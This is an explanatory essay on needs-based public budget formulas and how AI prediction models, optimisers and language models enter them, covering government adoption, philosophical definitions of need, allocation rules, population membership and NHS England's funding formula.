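# Whose Needs Count When AI Systems Allocate Public Budgets

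## How do needs-based budgets work, and where does AI enter?

A needs-based budget gives more public money to the places or people that need more of it. Governments budget this way for schools, health care, social care and local councils, among others. They usually use a needs-based formula, a published rule that divides a fixed sum among recipients according to estimated need and cost. With a formula, a ministry does not have to bargain with each council or school district, and recipients can work out why they received the amount they did.

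A formula also depends on estimates, such as how much more a poor district needs than a rich one. Officials have generally derived these from censuses, surveys and service records, using fairly simple statistics. AI systems can now supply the estimates, and some can propose how to divide the money. Here, "allocator" means anything that turns data and rules into a division of public money, whether a formula, a prediction model, an optimiser or a language model.

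### Four decisions inside one budget

Governments make four decisions before public money reaches anyone:

- how much to spend in total
- how to divide the total among purposes, such as schools, roads and defence
- how to divide the money for each purpose among places
- how to divide a place's money among people, by settling who qualifies for a service or payment and how much each person gets.

South Korea's 2027 budget contains clear examples of the first two. 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*, reported that the cabinet approved total spending of 820.9 trillion won on 1 September 2026, up 12.8% from the year before. A semiconductor boom had raised tax revenue, so the government could plan both higher spending and a smaller deficit. Dividing the total was a separate choice. Of the budget's 12 fields, the one covering industry, small business and energy grew fastest,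 from 31.8 trillion to 41.2 trillion won, in line with the government's stated priorities of semiconductors and AI.

The same budget changes how Korea funds local education. For 55 years, the size of the national grant followed domestic tax revenue. A new formula will take account of changes in the school-age population. This is unusual because a measure of need will help set the total grant. With most needs-based formulas, politicians fix the total first and the formula divides it among places.

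Officials who manage public money keep these decisions apart too. *Harnessing Emerging Digital Technologies toward a New Frontier of Public Financial Management* (Pattanayak, Rivero del Paso and colleagues, 2026), a technical note from the International Monetary Fund, distinguishes fiscal discipline from allocative efficiency. Fiscal discipline means controlling the public finances as a whole, and allocative efficiency means directing resources to the government's priorities. Neither definition mentions need, so a government that gives low priority to its poorest districts can meet both standards and still leave them underfunded.

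An AI system's success at one budget decision therefore does not carry over to the next. An accurate forecast of tax revenue helps a ministry set its total budget, but does not help it choose between clinics in two different towns.

### The standard formula

Most needs-based formulas are variations on one calculation:

recipient's share = (population × need weight × cost weight) ÷ (the sum of that product over all recipients)

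The need weight sets how much a person or area counts relative to the average. In an area with a need weight of 1.2, each resident counts as 1.2 people. The cost weight adjusts for differences in the price of providing a service. The same service may cost more in a rural area that has to run more, smaller schools, or in an expensive city that has to pay nurses more. Multiplying a recipient's population by both weights gives its weighted population, and each recipient gets money in proportion to that number.

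Suppose the government has £219m to divide between two areas, X and Y, with 100,000 people each. X has a need weight of 1.2 and a cost weight of 1.0. Y is better off but more expensive to serve, so it has a need weight of 0.9 and a cost weight of 1.1.

| Rule | Weighted population of X | Weighted population of Y | X receives | Y receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per head | 100,000 | 100,000 | £109.5m | £109.5m |
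| Need weights only | 120,000 | 90,000 | £125.1m | £93.9m |
| Need and cost weights | 120,000 | 99,000 | £120.0m | £99.0m |
| As above, with X's need weight at 1.3 | 130,000 | 99,000 | £124.3m | £94.7m |

With both weights in place, X receives £120m and Y receives £99m, or £1,000 for each weighted resident. The last row raises only X's need weight, from 1.2 to 1.3. This moves about £4.3m from Y to X, roughly £43 for every resident of Y, even though no one has moved house or become richer in Y. A newer census, a different poverty index, or one more variable in a statistical model could change the weight this much, and two competent analysts could reasonably disagree about it. Whoever settles the disagreement, including a statistician, is also deciding which area gets the £4.3m.

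X's weighted population rose by 8.3%, but its money rose by only 3.6%. The total is fixed, so X's larger claim lowers the funding per weighted resident in both areas, including X itself. In a larger system, X gains more and the loss is harder to see. Suppose X shares a budget with 199 areas like Y, again starting at £1,000 per weighted resident. The same change now brings X about £9.9m and costs each of the other areas about £50,000, or 0.05% of its allocation. An area that loses so little may never find out why, while X has a strong incentive to press for the change.

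The formula also doesn't show whether the money is enough, because it only sets shares of a given total. If the government halved the £219m, X and Y would each get half as much, but the weights would stay the same and the division would be as "needs-based" as before.

### Three roles for AI

AI can be used in this process to predict need, optimise allocations, or write a proposal. Each use leaves people with different decisions to make.

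AI enters the formula as a prediction model. Its builders choose a target variable, the outcome the model learns to predict, such as a patient's future cost or a pupil's failure to graduate. They train the model on past records in which the outcome is known, then apply it to current patients or pupils. The resulting scores set the need weight or determine who counts as needy, and the published rule then calculates the budgets. Nevada put such a prediction into its school formula. If a model predicts more illness in area X than the old index did, it might raise the need weight from 1.2 to 1.3. The table's last row shows the result. The wording of the published rule would stay the same. The target variable is the important choice, because even an accurate prediction of cost measures need only to the extent that cost follows need.

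An optimiser searches for the division that best meets a stated objective. The objective is what the allocator is told to maximise or satisfy, including any weights, limits and guarantees, and it can change the result far more than any weight does. Let x and y be the allocations to X and Y in millions of pounds, which must add up to 219. If officials ask for the largest value of 120 × log(x) + 99 × log(y), the answer is £120m for X and £99m for Y, as in the formula. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, where each extra pound does less good than the one before, so the optimiser moves money until the last pound does equal good in both areas (120/x = 99/y). The standard formula therefore gives the same result as maximising this objective, although its designers may never have written one down.

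Now suppose that officials assume no diminishing returns and credit every pound with 1.2 units of benefit in X and 0.9 in Y. The optimiser then gives all £219m to X. This is the correct solution to the objective it received, which assigns less benefit to each pound spent on Y's residents. To prevent this, officials would have to change the objective or add a funding floor, a minimum amount for each recipient.

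An official can ask a language model to propose a division of a budget by describing the areas, the sum and perhaps some principles in ordinary words. This takes very little preparation, and the official need not state any weights. Y's council can challenge a formula by asking why its need weight is 0.9 and arguing for 0.95, but a prompt may leave it no such number to dispute. The model can write out reasons for its figures, but those reasons are also generated output and may not describe how it arrived at the figures. Most of what researchers know about how language models divide budgets comes from experiments.

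The roles can also combine. A prediction model might estimate need in each district and pass its estimates to an optimiser, while a language model drafts the explanation for councillors.

### What governments were doing by late 2026

Most government use of AI in budgeting is for forecasting, monitoring and paperwork, which fall outside all three roles. The fullest survey is *AI in public financial management*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It separates predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes, from prescriptive AI, which suggests courses of action, and finds that finance ministries have cautiously favoured prediction and task automation. One reason is that if a system recommends the spending, governments have to work out again who is accountable for it, and auditors have to learn how to check it.

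Pattanayak and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which fewer than a quarter of budget and accounting departments in OECD countries used AI or robotic process automation, software that carries out routine steps such as data entry. Because the figure combines the two, the share using AI alone may have been lower. The survey predates the spread of generative AI.

More recent interviews suggest that new AI tools changed office work before they changed budgets. Global Government Forum's *Future of the finance ministry* (2026) draws on interviews with ten senior figures from finance ministries, including those of Singapore, Estonia and Australia. All the ministries had at least begun to experiment with AI, mostly for general tasks such as summarising data, preparing presentations and taking minutes. Even the most digitally ambitious were still running pilots, and nearly all the leaders named confidentiality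 as a barrier. One country's "Budget Bot" brings together historical data to improve fiscal policy advice. The sample is small, but Microsoft, which sells AI to governments, was a partner in the study, so there was no obvious incentive to understate adoption.

Forecasting is well established by comparison. Sweden's financial management authority has built a machine-learning forecast of economic output that shows how much each variable contributes. Australia's veterans' affairs department uses a model that simulates each beneficiary's future cost to the government, and officials use it to estimate budgets and cost new policies. The Australian model comes closer to need because it follows individuals. But it predicts what the department will spend under given rules, and a veteran who never applies for help costs the department nothing, however ill that person may be.

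Three countries illustrate monitoring:

- South Korea introduced dBrain+, a national financial management system, in 2022. It connects 63 systems from 46 institutions, including the tax service and the central bank, and its AI modules scan economic and fiscal data for risks and supply indicators to the officials who decide on spending.
- Indonesia's AI Financial Advisor, or AIFA, analyses the fiscal performance of subnational governments in real time. It also screens for fraud by comparing the leading digits in accounts with the pattern that genuine figures tend to follow.
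- France's tax agency runs a warning system for municipalities in financial difficulty. Its newer model learned from four years of data to predict the fifth.

Of the three cases, the OECD gives test results only for the French one. In a 2022 experiment covering 2,500 municipalities, the model identified around 40%, or about 1,000, as facing difficulties. The older algorithm had missed around 17% of that group, or some 170 municipalities. These figures don't show whether the model was better at detecting trouble or raised more false alarms, which depends on how many of the 170 did run into trouble. For now, a warning leads to financial advice and help with corrective measures. If the government attached grants to the warnings, the model would help decide who gets money, and a false alarm would cost other municipalities money.

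In October 2026 the newspaper Ведомости reported in *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026) that Russia's finance ministry planned to use AI models in its forecasts of federal revenue. A month later the magazine Эксперт reported in *Антон Силуанов* that the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, wanted AI in full use across the ministry's main areas of work by the next budget cycle, both as an assistant and as a source of a "second opinion". A deputy minister added that AI already helps to review government departments' requests for new budget lines.

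Olga Borisova, an academic at a university attached to the Russian government, described three pilots in an account summarised by Infox.ru in *Минфин готовит ИИ к полноценной работе в бюджетном процессе* (2026). In one, an AI agent makes the first check of departments' requests for budget lines and leaves unusual cases to a person. Another tests revenue forecasts. In the third, which concerns requests for additional money, the system is meant to pick out duplicates, compare new proposals with existing measures and look at the history of earlier ones. This pilot is the closest to allocation, because a department whose request the software labels a duplicate may find it harder to get the money. The Rostov region has similar plans. Денисова (2026), in *В Ростовской области ИИ будет помогать управлять бюджетом*, reported that it was developing a system to forecast revenue and calculate the consequences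 of management decisions. None of these plans has AI decide how to divide the budget.

Governments have made less progress in using AI to optimise spending. The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025) mentions research suggesting that AI could target spending at several objectives at once, including some that people see as conflicting, and could shift allocations when the economy changes unexpectedly. The report identified no government doing this.

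Surveys of finance ministries can miss allocation by education, health and welfare bodies, which often run their own formulas and eligibility rules. A prediction can enter a school formula without the national treasury's involvement. Some of the most consequential automation has been in decisions about individual people, and it did not need AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with an average of their annual income from tax records. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work and properly claiming support. According to the OECD, the scheme issued 470,000 incorrect debt notices, and recipients had to find old pay records to prove them wrong.

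## What is a need, and who has a claim?

Someone has to decide what a need weight should measure before a statistician or a prediction model can estimate it. Philosophers, social policy researchers and health economists define need differently, and their definitions can favour different people. Because the money will not cover every need, a government also has to choose a rule for sharing it and decide whose needs count.

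### Need as protection from serious harm

The political theorist Brian Barry argued that a statement of need is incomplete until it includes a purpose, as in "A needs X in order to do Y." A person can need insulin to stay alive, a sunhat to avoid sunburn or new leather seats to restore a Ferrari. On this view, the moral importance of a need depends entirely on its purpose, so a ministry could drop the word "need" without losing anything and ask which purposes deserve public money.

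According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the philosopher David Wiggins distinguished instrumental needs from categorical ones. An instrumental need can serve almost any purpose, while a categorical need is something a person must have to avoid harm, a purpose fixed by the meaning of the word. An arsonist needs a match only instrumentally, so nobody has a reason to hand one over. Spicker (1993), in *Needs as claims*, starts from the similar idea that people need things if they will suffer negative effects without them.

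Wiggins gave the most moral weight to vital needs. A need is vital if going without causes grave harm, the need is hard to change, and hardly anything else would meet it. Insulin is a vital need for someone with type 1 diabetes. A bus route might be one for a patient who has no other way to reach dialysis, but not for a commuter who could take the train.

This still leaves open what counts as harm. Len Doyal and Ian Gough named two basic needs, physical health and the mental competence to deliberate and choose. They derived from these a longer list that researchers can measure, including clean water, protective housing and economic security. David Miller argued that people suffer harm if they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society. On this view, food is a need everywhere, and literacy is a need in any technologically advanced society. If Miller is right, a need index has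 to change as living standards change, and a formula that keeps the same indicators for 30 years will gradually stop measuring need accurately.

James Griffin raised a difficulty for anyone who puts needs ahead of wants. Suppose a group of scholars can have either exercise equipment, which serves their health, or a library extension, which they value more. A needs-based budget would buy the equipment. Griffin thought the scholars themselves should weigh their health against whatever else they value. Defenders of putting needs first reply that officials can involve people in defining their own needs, and several of the main theories require this.

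### Four definitions that agencies use

Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, started from practice. He asked what administrators and researchers meant when they said that someone needed a service, and found four definitions:

- Normative need is what an expert says it is. The expert sets a desirable standard, such as an adequate diet, and anyone below it is in need. Experts may disagree, and their standards may reflect the values of their own class.
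- Felt need is what people say they need when someone asks them. They may not know that a service exists, or may not want to admit that they have lost their independence. Others may ask for more than they need.
- Expressed need is felt need that has led to a request, as on a hospital waiting list. It leaves out everyone who did not ask.
- Comparative need is found by looking at who already receives a service. If other people share their characteristics but do not receive it, they are in need too.

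Bradshaw's four definitions of need often give different results. Public health experts wanted fluoride in the water supply long before the public felt any need for it, so the need was purely normative. Someone who qualifies for a means-tested benefit, wants it and resembles existing claimants, but never applies, has every kind of need except expressed need. Stigma, distance, charges or a complicated form could explain why they don't apply. When a health visitor calls on a mother who does not want the visit, the need is normative and comparative but neither felt nor expressed. Bradshaw left policymakers to decide which combinations were "real" need, meaning need that it is appropriate to try to meet.

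Prediction models trained on past service records automate the comparative definition. Bradshaw described an early version, in which local health authorities kept registers of babies at risk, based on conditions such as a forceps delivery or an older mother. He thought the hard part was identifying the characteristics that mattered, and machine learning can help with that. He also objected that if area A is in need compared with area B, B may still have too little, and machine learning does not solve this problem. People missing from the records are a further problem, which is one of measurement.

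### Need as capacity to benefit

Health economists added a condition that the other definitions lack. Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, argued that a person can need health care only if the care would improve their health, slow its decline or postpone death. A survey that measures illness therefore does not measure need. Measuring need requires comparing how a person would fare with care and without it, and how ill they are today matters only so far as it affects that difference.

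Culyer distinguished need from capacity to benefit, though people often confuse the two. Capacity to benefit is the amount of health a person could gain, and need is the money required to use up that capacity by cost-effective means. If €10,000 of treatment would give one patient ten more healthy years and another patient only one, their capacities differ widely but their needs are equal.

In *Need, equality and social justice*, Culyer and Wagstaff also denied that distributing care according to need and making people more equal were linked in any way. A budget can follow need in Culyer's sense and leave patients more unequal than before, even though people commonly defend needs-based budgets as a way to reduce inequality.

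### A patient whom treatment barely helps

Suppose a woman is severely ill, and the best available treatment would improve her condition only slightly. Under Wiggins's definition, the harm she faces is as grave as any. But the treatment would prevent little of it, so her need for the treatment is less clear than her need for help.

Bradshaw's four definitions of need could give different answers about whether a patient needs a treatment. She may feel a need, and she expresses it if she joins the waiting list. If similar patients already receive the treatment and she does not, she has a comparative need. An expert may still find no normative need if the available skills cannot solve her problem.

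On Culyer's definition, a patient needs a treatment if it is cost-effective and would do her any good. If it would do nothing, she does not need it, however ill she is. The size of her need depends on cost, so a patient who would keep improving very slightly through years of expensive care has a larger need than one whom a single cheap operation would cure. As Carter, Gordon and Watt (2016) point out in *Competing principles for allocating health care resources*, Culyer accepted that this made need a poor basis for dividing money.

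In Culyer's example, two patients, Charlie and Dawn, are equally ill and would need equal spending to reach their full potential, but there is not enough money for both to reach it. Treatment could restore Dawn to full health but would help Charlie only modestly. Equal need implies equal spending, which would leave Dawn healthier than Charlie. To keep them equally healthy, the hospital would have to spend more on Charlie, even though the money would help him less.

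The patient may also need something that a health budget does not buy. *Medical need and health need* distinguishes among needs that medicine could address, needs that it addresses best, and needs that only it can address. If better housing would help her more than any drug, a health formula could measure her need accurately and still allocate the money to the wrong department.

Part of this disagreement is only about the word "need". People can agree that the woman is very ill and that treatment would help her a little, and still disagree about whether to call this a large need. They still have to decide how much money to spend on her when other patients are waiting.

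### Five ways to divide the same money

Suppose districts A, B and C have equal populations. An index measures unmet need, with zero meaning that residents have everything they need. A scores 10, B scores 30 and C scores 50. Each €100 per head lowers the score by 4 points in A, 5 in B and 2 in C, until it reaches zero. The three per-head grants must add up to €900.

| Rule | Grant to A | Grant to B | Grant to C | Shortfall left in A, B, C | Total points removed |
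|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal grants | €300 | €300 | €300 | 0, 15, 44 | 31 |
| In proportion to shortfall | €100 | €300 | €500 | 6, 15, 40 | 29 |
| Largest total reduction | €250 | €600 | €50 | 0, 0, 49 | 41 |
| Worst off first | €0 | €0 | €900 | 10, 30, 32 | 18 |
| Nobody above 35, then largest reduction | €0 | €150 | €750 | 10, 22.5, 35 | 22.5 |

C's grant ranges from €50 to €900 depending on the rule, although nobody disputes the facts about the districts. Someone could defend at least four of the five rows as "according to need", so an official who asks a language model to divide the money that way has not told it which row to produce. Who should choose the rule is a question about authority, but anyone choosing would have to consider the arguments for and against each one.

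#### Equal grants

Equal grants don't require an index of need, so no one has to estimate need and districts can't gain by exaggerating it. No district has to present itself as deprived to get its share. Equal grants also give something to everyone, which some philosophers count as a form of respect.

But the districts are not alike. District A needs only €250 per head to close its gap, so its last €50 removes nothing, while the same €50 would remove 2.5 points in B. District C, the worst off, improves least. Culyer (2015) concludes more generally in *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care* that equal resources typically lead to unequal health.

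#### Grants in proportion to shortfall

This rule is closest to the usual meaning of "needs-based". It follows Aristotle's principle that people should be treated alike where they are alike and differently in proportion to how they differ. The standard formula gives the same result when each district's need weight is proportional to its shortfall and costs are the same.

In the example, C receives five times as much as A but closes only 20% of its gap, while A closes 40% and B closes 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where the problem remains even though conversion rates are identical. One person is 1,000 kilocalories short of an adequate diet and another is 500 short, with only 600 available. Proportional shares of 400 and 200 leave the hungrier person 600 short and the other 300 short.

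Redefining need changes the shares again. If need means the money required to close the gap, as Culyer proposed, then A needs €250 per head, B needs €600 and C needs €2,500. Proportional grants would be about €67, €161 and €672 per head, and each district would close 27% of its gap. So two ministries could both promise grants "in proportion to need" and give C amounts that differ by €172 per head.

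#### The largest total reduction

An optimiser set to remove as many points as possible would fund B first, then A, and give C the remaining €50. This removes 41 points, more than any other rule would. Culyer's moral argument for this approach is that if health matters because people need it to live well, then wasting a chance to improve it is wrong. In 1996 the British government said the purpose of its health service was to secure the greatest possible improvement in health from the resources available.

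C's residents could answer that the extra points all went to other people. They were the worst off, and the rule does nothing about that because they were also the hardest to help. The health economist Alan Williams and others called this double jeopardy. Much of the public seems to share the objection. Carter and colleagues cite a review of 64 studies in which people tended to value health gains more when the gains reduced inequality.

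The reason money does so little in C also matters. The district may be remote, its problems may be long-standing, or its council may be badly run. A standard formula gives an expensive area more money through a higher cost weight, while the maximising rule gives it less because each euro yields fewer points there. A ministry that replaced its formula with an optimiser could therefore reverse its policy towards rural areas without intending to.

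#### The worst off first

This rule gives every euro to whichever district is furthest behind. C receives all €900 but is still 32 points short and behind B. Another €100 would bring the two level. The argument for the rule is that the person in the worst condition has the strongest claim, however expensive it is to meet. Culyer reached a similar position from a preference for equal health. *Need, equity and equality in health and health care* (Culyer and Wagstaff, 1992) compared several principles and found that all except equality of health led to anomalies and inequity.

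Each €100 moved from B to C removes 2 points in C but forgoes the 5 it would have removed in B. The rule would still give C everything if its residents gained only a tenth of a point from each €100. This is like spending a hospital's whole budget on the severely ill patient in the earlier example. Strict equality could also justify making A and B poorer even if C gained nothing, a problem that priority for the worst off avoids.

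#### A limit on how far anyone may fall behind

Under this rule, the government first brings everyone up to a minimum, here a shortfall of no more than 35 points, and then spends the rest where it reduces the shortfall most. C needs €750 to reach the limit, and B gets the remaining €150. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether people have enough, but that once they do, it doesn't matter if some have more. The limit also protects C from neglect without giving it an unlimited claim on the budget.

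The allocation then depends on where the limit is set. With a limit of 40, C would get €500, B would get €400 and B's shortfall would fall to 10. Moving the limit from 40 to 35 leaves C 5 points better off and B 12.5 points worse off. A limit of 30 would cost €1,000 for C alone, which the government does not have. Roger Crisp, who proposed a threshold of this kind for the British health service, acknowledged that the key question for anyone who holds this view is where the threshold falls.

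#### Weighting the worse off more heavily

Crisp's broader proposal was to count improvements for everyone but to multiply them by how badly off each person was at the start. If the weights equal the original shortfalls, €100 spent in B counts as 150 weighted points (5 points × a shortfall of 30), compared with 100 in C and 40 in A. B gets €600 and C gets €300, which leaves shortfalls of 10 in A, 0 in B and 44 in C. C would get money before B only if a point in C counted more than 2.5 times as much as a point in B.

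A weight like this makes the trade-off explicit, but many small gains can still outweigh one large one. If enough people have headaches, curing them could take priority over a kidney transplant. Crisp used his threshold to exclude such minor needs until serious ones had been attended to. The weighted rule also raises a question of fairness between people with equal needs, because if two people have the same injury, it favours the one who is cheaper to treat.

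Carter and colleagues found a similar spread in an example with two equally ill patients and six treatments. Giving money in proportion to illness gave each patient three treatments, while equalising their final health gave one patient about 5.3. Only two of the eight principles they compared took account of both how ill a patient was and how much each treatment would help.

### Should a model predict hardship or benefit?

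These rules require different predictions. To rank districts by shortfall, a model only has to predict how badly off people will be without the money. To achieve the largest total reduction, it has to predict how much the money will help, which is harder because nobody observes the same person both with and without it.

Governments often predict hardship and assume that the people at greatest risk will benefit most. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested this assumption using data from five randomised trials: capital grants for very poor families in India, job training and smaller school classes in the United States, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average. The job training trial showed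 no such pattern, and the estimates in all five were too uncertain to support much confidence. Risk also explained little of why some individuals gained more than others.

In practice, choosing people by predicted benefit produced a statistically significant improvement over choosing them by risk in only one of the five trials, the class-size trial. The researchers then simulated a much more accurate model by letting it use outcomes that had already happened. With that model, targeting by benefit did better in all five trials, and it usually still did better when they deliberately biased the data or gave extra weight to people at high risk. To prefer targeting by risk, a policymaker would usually have had to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th.

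The simulation is a best case, since no real model has access to the outcomes it is predicting. Some of its advantage may also come from the method, because the researchers used the same outcomes to rank people and to score the result. Still, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), which studied a separate cash transfer programme in Kenya, supports the same conclusion. It found that selecting recipients only by deprivation was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive.

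Both studies concern individuals and a single programme at a time, so they do not settle how to divide a national schools budget. They do show that people's hardship is a weak guide to how much they would benefit from help. To direct money where it will do the most good, a ministry has to run trials or collect much richer data first. If it wants to help the worst off because they are the worst off, it can use a prediction of hardship directly, but it should defend its choice on those grounds, not by assuming that the money will do the most good there.

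### Who belongs to the population served?

Every rule so far took the population as given. In a real formula, leaving people out of the count changes the result, just as lowering their need weight would. Suppose each of the three districts has 100,000 residents, and the government divides €90m equally per counted resident. If it decides not to count 10,000 undocumented migrants in B, B's grant falls from €30m to about €27.9m, and A and C gain about €1m each. If B's clinics and schools still serve everyone who lives there, all its residents lose, including citizens.

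Deciding whom to count when dividing the money is separate from deciding whom to let use the service, and the two groups can differ. A hospital may have to treat emergency patients whom its funding formula left out. A formula may count prisoners as residents of the town where the prison stands, although they cannot use the town's parks or libraries.

#### Membership

Those who would limit a budget to members usually argue that people who share a society owe one another more than they owe strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one common view is that a state must meet a wide range of its own citizens' needs, including expensive medical treatment, but must help outsiders only when lives are at risk, as in a famine or an epidemic. Others reply that a need is just as serious on either side of a border, and that when one state cannot meet its citizens' needs, other states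 must do so.

Even those who accept the argument have to say who counts as a member. Citizenship is easy to check, but it excludes a foreign nurse who has worked and paid taxes in a town for 20 years and includes a citizen who left at age two. Residence fits most local services better, because people need schools, clinics and clean water where they live. Miller's account of need also seems to support using residence. If literacy is necessary for a decent life in a particular society, a child who grows up there needs it, whatever passport the child holds.

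A supporter of a citizenship test can answer that a residence test rewards people who entered or stayed unlawfully, and that funding services for them weakens a state's control over its membership to some degree. That is an argument about immigration policy, and it is stronger against adults than against their children, who did not choose where to live. Checking immigration status at a clinic may also deter lawful residents from seeking care, and an untreated infection can spread to citizens.

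#### Being affected

Perhaps everyone a budget affects has a claim on it. This would include commuters, who use a city's roads, police and emergency rooms by day but live and vote elsewhere. It would also include people not yet born, who will inherit the debts, reservoirs and climate.

Taken literally, the principle includes almost everyone. Funding a local port affects exporters on other continents, and not funding a clinic abroad affects the people who would have used it. A narrower version would give everyone affected a claim to have their interests considered, but only people who depend on a service would have a claim to money for it. Commuters would then count towards a city's transport and emergency budgets but not its school budget. A formula can do this by counting a different population for each service.

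Future people are harder to include in the formula because they can't be counted and have no present shortfall. The decisions that affect them most are how much to spend in total and how much to invest, which the formula takes as given. Lukas Meyer and Thomas Pölzler have proposed that the living owe later generations enough to meet their basic needs. But it is hard to name needs that will still be basic in a society whose culture and technology nobody can foresee.

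#### Being subject to the law

A third argument is that when a state forces people to obey its laws, it owes them something in return, whether or not it regards them as members. Prisoners are the clearest case, because the state has taken away their ability to find a doctor or earn a living. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs was unconstitutional, partly because prisoners have to rely on the authorities for treatment.

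The argument also covers undocumented migrants, and the US Supreme Court accepted it for their children's schooling in *Plyler v. Doe* (1982). By five votes to four, the Court struck down a Texas law that withheld state money for educating children who had not been legally admitted to the country. The US Constitution guarantees equal protection to any person within a state's jurisdiction, and the majority held that this included the children. The dissenting justices thought elected legislators should decide. The ruling concerned schooling, so it did not give undocumented adults a general right to public services.

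Tourists are subject to the law too, and few people think that a two-week visit creates a claim to a pension. Supporters can reply that a person's claim should grow with the length of their stay and with how much of their life the state controls. Long-term residents would then have a claim to most services, prisoners to nearly everything they cannot obtain for themselves, and visitors to emergency care and police protection. Future people would have no claim on this basis, because the law does not yet bind them.

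Children have a strong claim under all three arguments. They are members, budgets affect them for longer than they affect adults, and they have to obey laws they had no part in making. But they can't vote, and most can't apply for a service without an adult's help. If officials rely on felt or expressed need, they will mostly hear from parents, and from some parents much more than others.

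## Can need be measured?

No government records need directly, so officials estimate it from a measurable proxy, usually past use of public services or past spending on them. Analysts identify which characteristics were associated with heavy use or high spending, and a funding formula then gives more money to places where those characteristics are common. England funds its health service and its councils this way.

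### How hospital bills become a need weight

NHS England passes most of the health service's budget to integrated care boards, regional bodies that pay for local care. According to NHS England's *Allocations*, a statistical formula makes this distribution "fair and objective".

Each board's target is its share of the country's weighted population. As NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) explains, separate models supply the weights for different services, and the model for general hospital care counts for 60% of the need in boards' core budgets. NHS England's *Update of the formula for general and acute hospital services* (2022) describes how analysts built that model:

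1. They took people registered with a general practitioner (GP) in April 2018 and priced the hospital care each one received in 2018/19, from outpatient appointments to days in critical care. Any cost above £100,000 counted as £100,000.
2. They ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each characteristic adds to cost when the others stay the same. The characteristics included age, sex, household type, ethnicity, local deprivation and the diagnoses that hospitals had recorded over the previous two years.
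3. They removed the effect of supply, meaning how easily people can get care where they live.
4. They used what was left to predict a cost for each person, and added up the predictions for each GP practice and then for each area. An area whose predicted cost per person is 10% above the national average has a need weight of 1.1.

The third step matters because people who live near a large hospital tend to use it more, even when they are no sicker. Suppose the regression estimates a person's yearly cost as £400, plus £600 for each recorded illness, minus £5 for each minute of travel to hospital. Two areas each average one recorded illness per person, but residents of the first travel for 10 minutes and residents of the second for 40. The first area costs £950 per person and the second £800. A formula based on those costs would give the first area more money per person because its residents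 live closer to a hospital. The analysts instead set travel time to the national average for everyone. If that is 25 minutes, both areas get a predicted cost of £875 per person and the same need weight.

This correction works only if hospitals record illness equally well in both places. If distance also stops some people in the second area from seeing a specialist, the area's records might show 0.8 illnesses per person when the true figure is 1. Its predicted cost is then £755, about 14% below the first area's. Setting travel time to the average does not account for the missing diagnoses.

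The hospital model explains 89.4% of the variation in cost between GP practices, up from 85.0% for its predecessor. But this figure measures how well the model predicts spending, which can differ from need. For example, the model flags patients who recently had private treatment and predicts lower spending on them, because they tend to use less NHS care. They may be just as ill as other patients. The model also doesn't estimate anyone's capacity to benefit.

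Other parts of the formula rest on thinner evidence. Community health services include district nursing, podiatry, physiotherapy and speech therapy. No national dataset existed when analysts built the model for these services, so they used local records of contacts with district nurses, who account for 18% of community spending. NHS England kept the model for 2026/27 because consistent national data did not yet go back far enough to replace it. It also kept the hospital weights derived from 2018/19 costs and applied them to newer population figures.

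### When better records look like greater need

Changes in how hospitals record diagnoses can move money between areas. Between 2013 and 2018, the average number of diagnoses hospitals recorded per stay rose from 3.83 to 5.37 in London and from 3.99 to 5.07 in the North East and Yorkshire. Over the same period, a new price list gave hospitals more reason to record complications by increasing the number of prices from 1,300 to about 2,000.

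When analysts updated the hospital model with the newer data, measured need shifted towards areas with younger populations, including London, and away from the North East and Yorkshire. In 18 of 106 areas, the weighted population fell by more than 5%. The newer data accounted for 85% of the fall in those areas, and changes to the model accounted for the rest. NHS England concluded that hospitals had previously recorded too few diagnoses for younger patients, so the new estimates were more accurate. It did not think that younger people had become sicker or older people healthier.

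That explanation is plausible, because the sickest patients already had long lists of diagnoses, with less room for more. But if it is right, the old formula had underfunded some areas for years because of how their hospitals filled in forms. The analysts tried to limit the problem by counting no more than 12 secondary diagnoses per record, although the data allowed 23. Counting every diagnosis would have made patients look sicker at hospitals that recorded far more diagnoses than others.

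### How much money should go to unmet need?

Records of past use can't reveal unmet need, the need of people who were never served. In the hospital regression, some ethnic groups had lower costs than White British patients with otherwise similar characteristics, so applying the results directly would give an area less money for each resident from those groups. The Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation, the expert committee that oversees the formula, assumed that the lower costs reflected unmet need and set the negative figures to zero. NHS England acknowledged that the correct figure was probably above zero in many cases, but the data did not show how far above.

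The formula also makes a general adjustment for unmet need and health inequalities by dividing a share of each budget according to avoidable deaths, those that prevention or timely treatment could have averted. In 2026/27 the share is 10.2% for core services, 15% for primary medical care (mainly GP services) and 5% for specialised services.

The size of the share based on avoidable deaths can affect an area's target as much as anything in the regression. Suppose an area has an average need weight of 1.0 from the hospital and other models, but a weight of 1.5 on avoidable deaths. With a share of 10.2%, its combined weight is 0.898 × 1.0 + 0.102 × 1.5, or about 1.05. If the government doubled the share, the weight would rise to about 1.10, and the area's target would grow by almost 5% without any change in its residents' health.

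The committee has never found an evidence-based way to set the size of the share. NHS England's *Review of the health inequalities adjustment to the CCG funding formulae* (2022) called it "a policy decision rather than a technical judgment". Researchers were then working on a separate measure of unmet need and expected results that year. The committee still could not recommend a figure for 2026/27, and the three shares did not change. They differ because of a judgement about how much each kind of service can reduce inequality.

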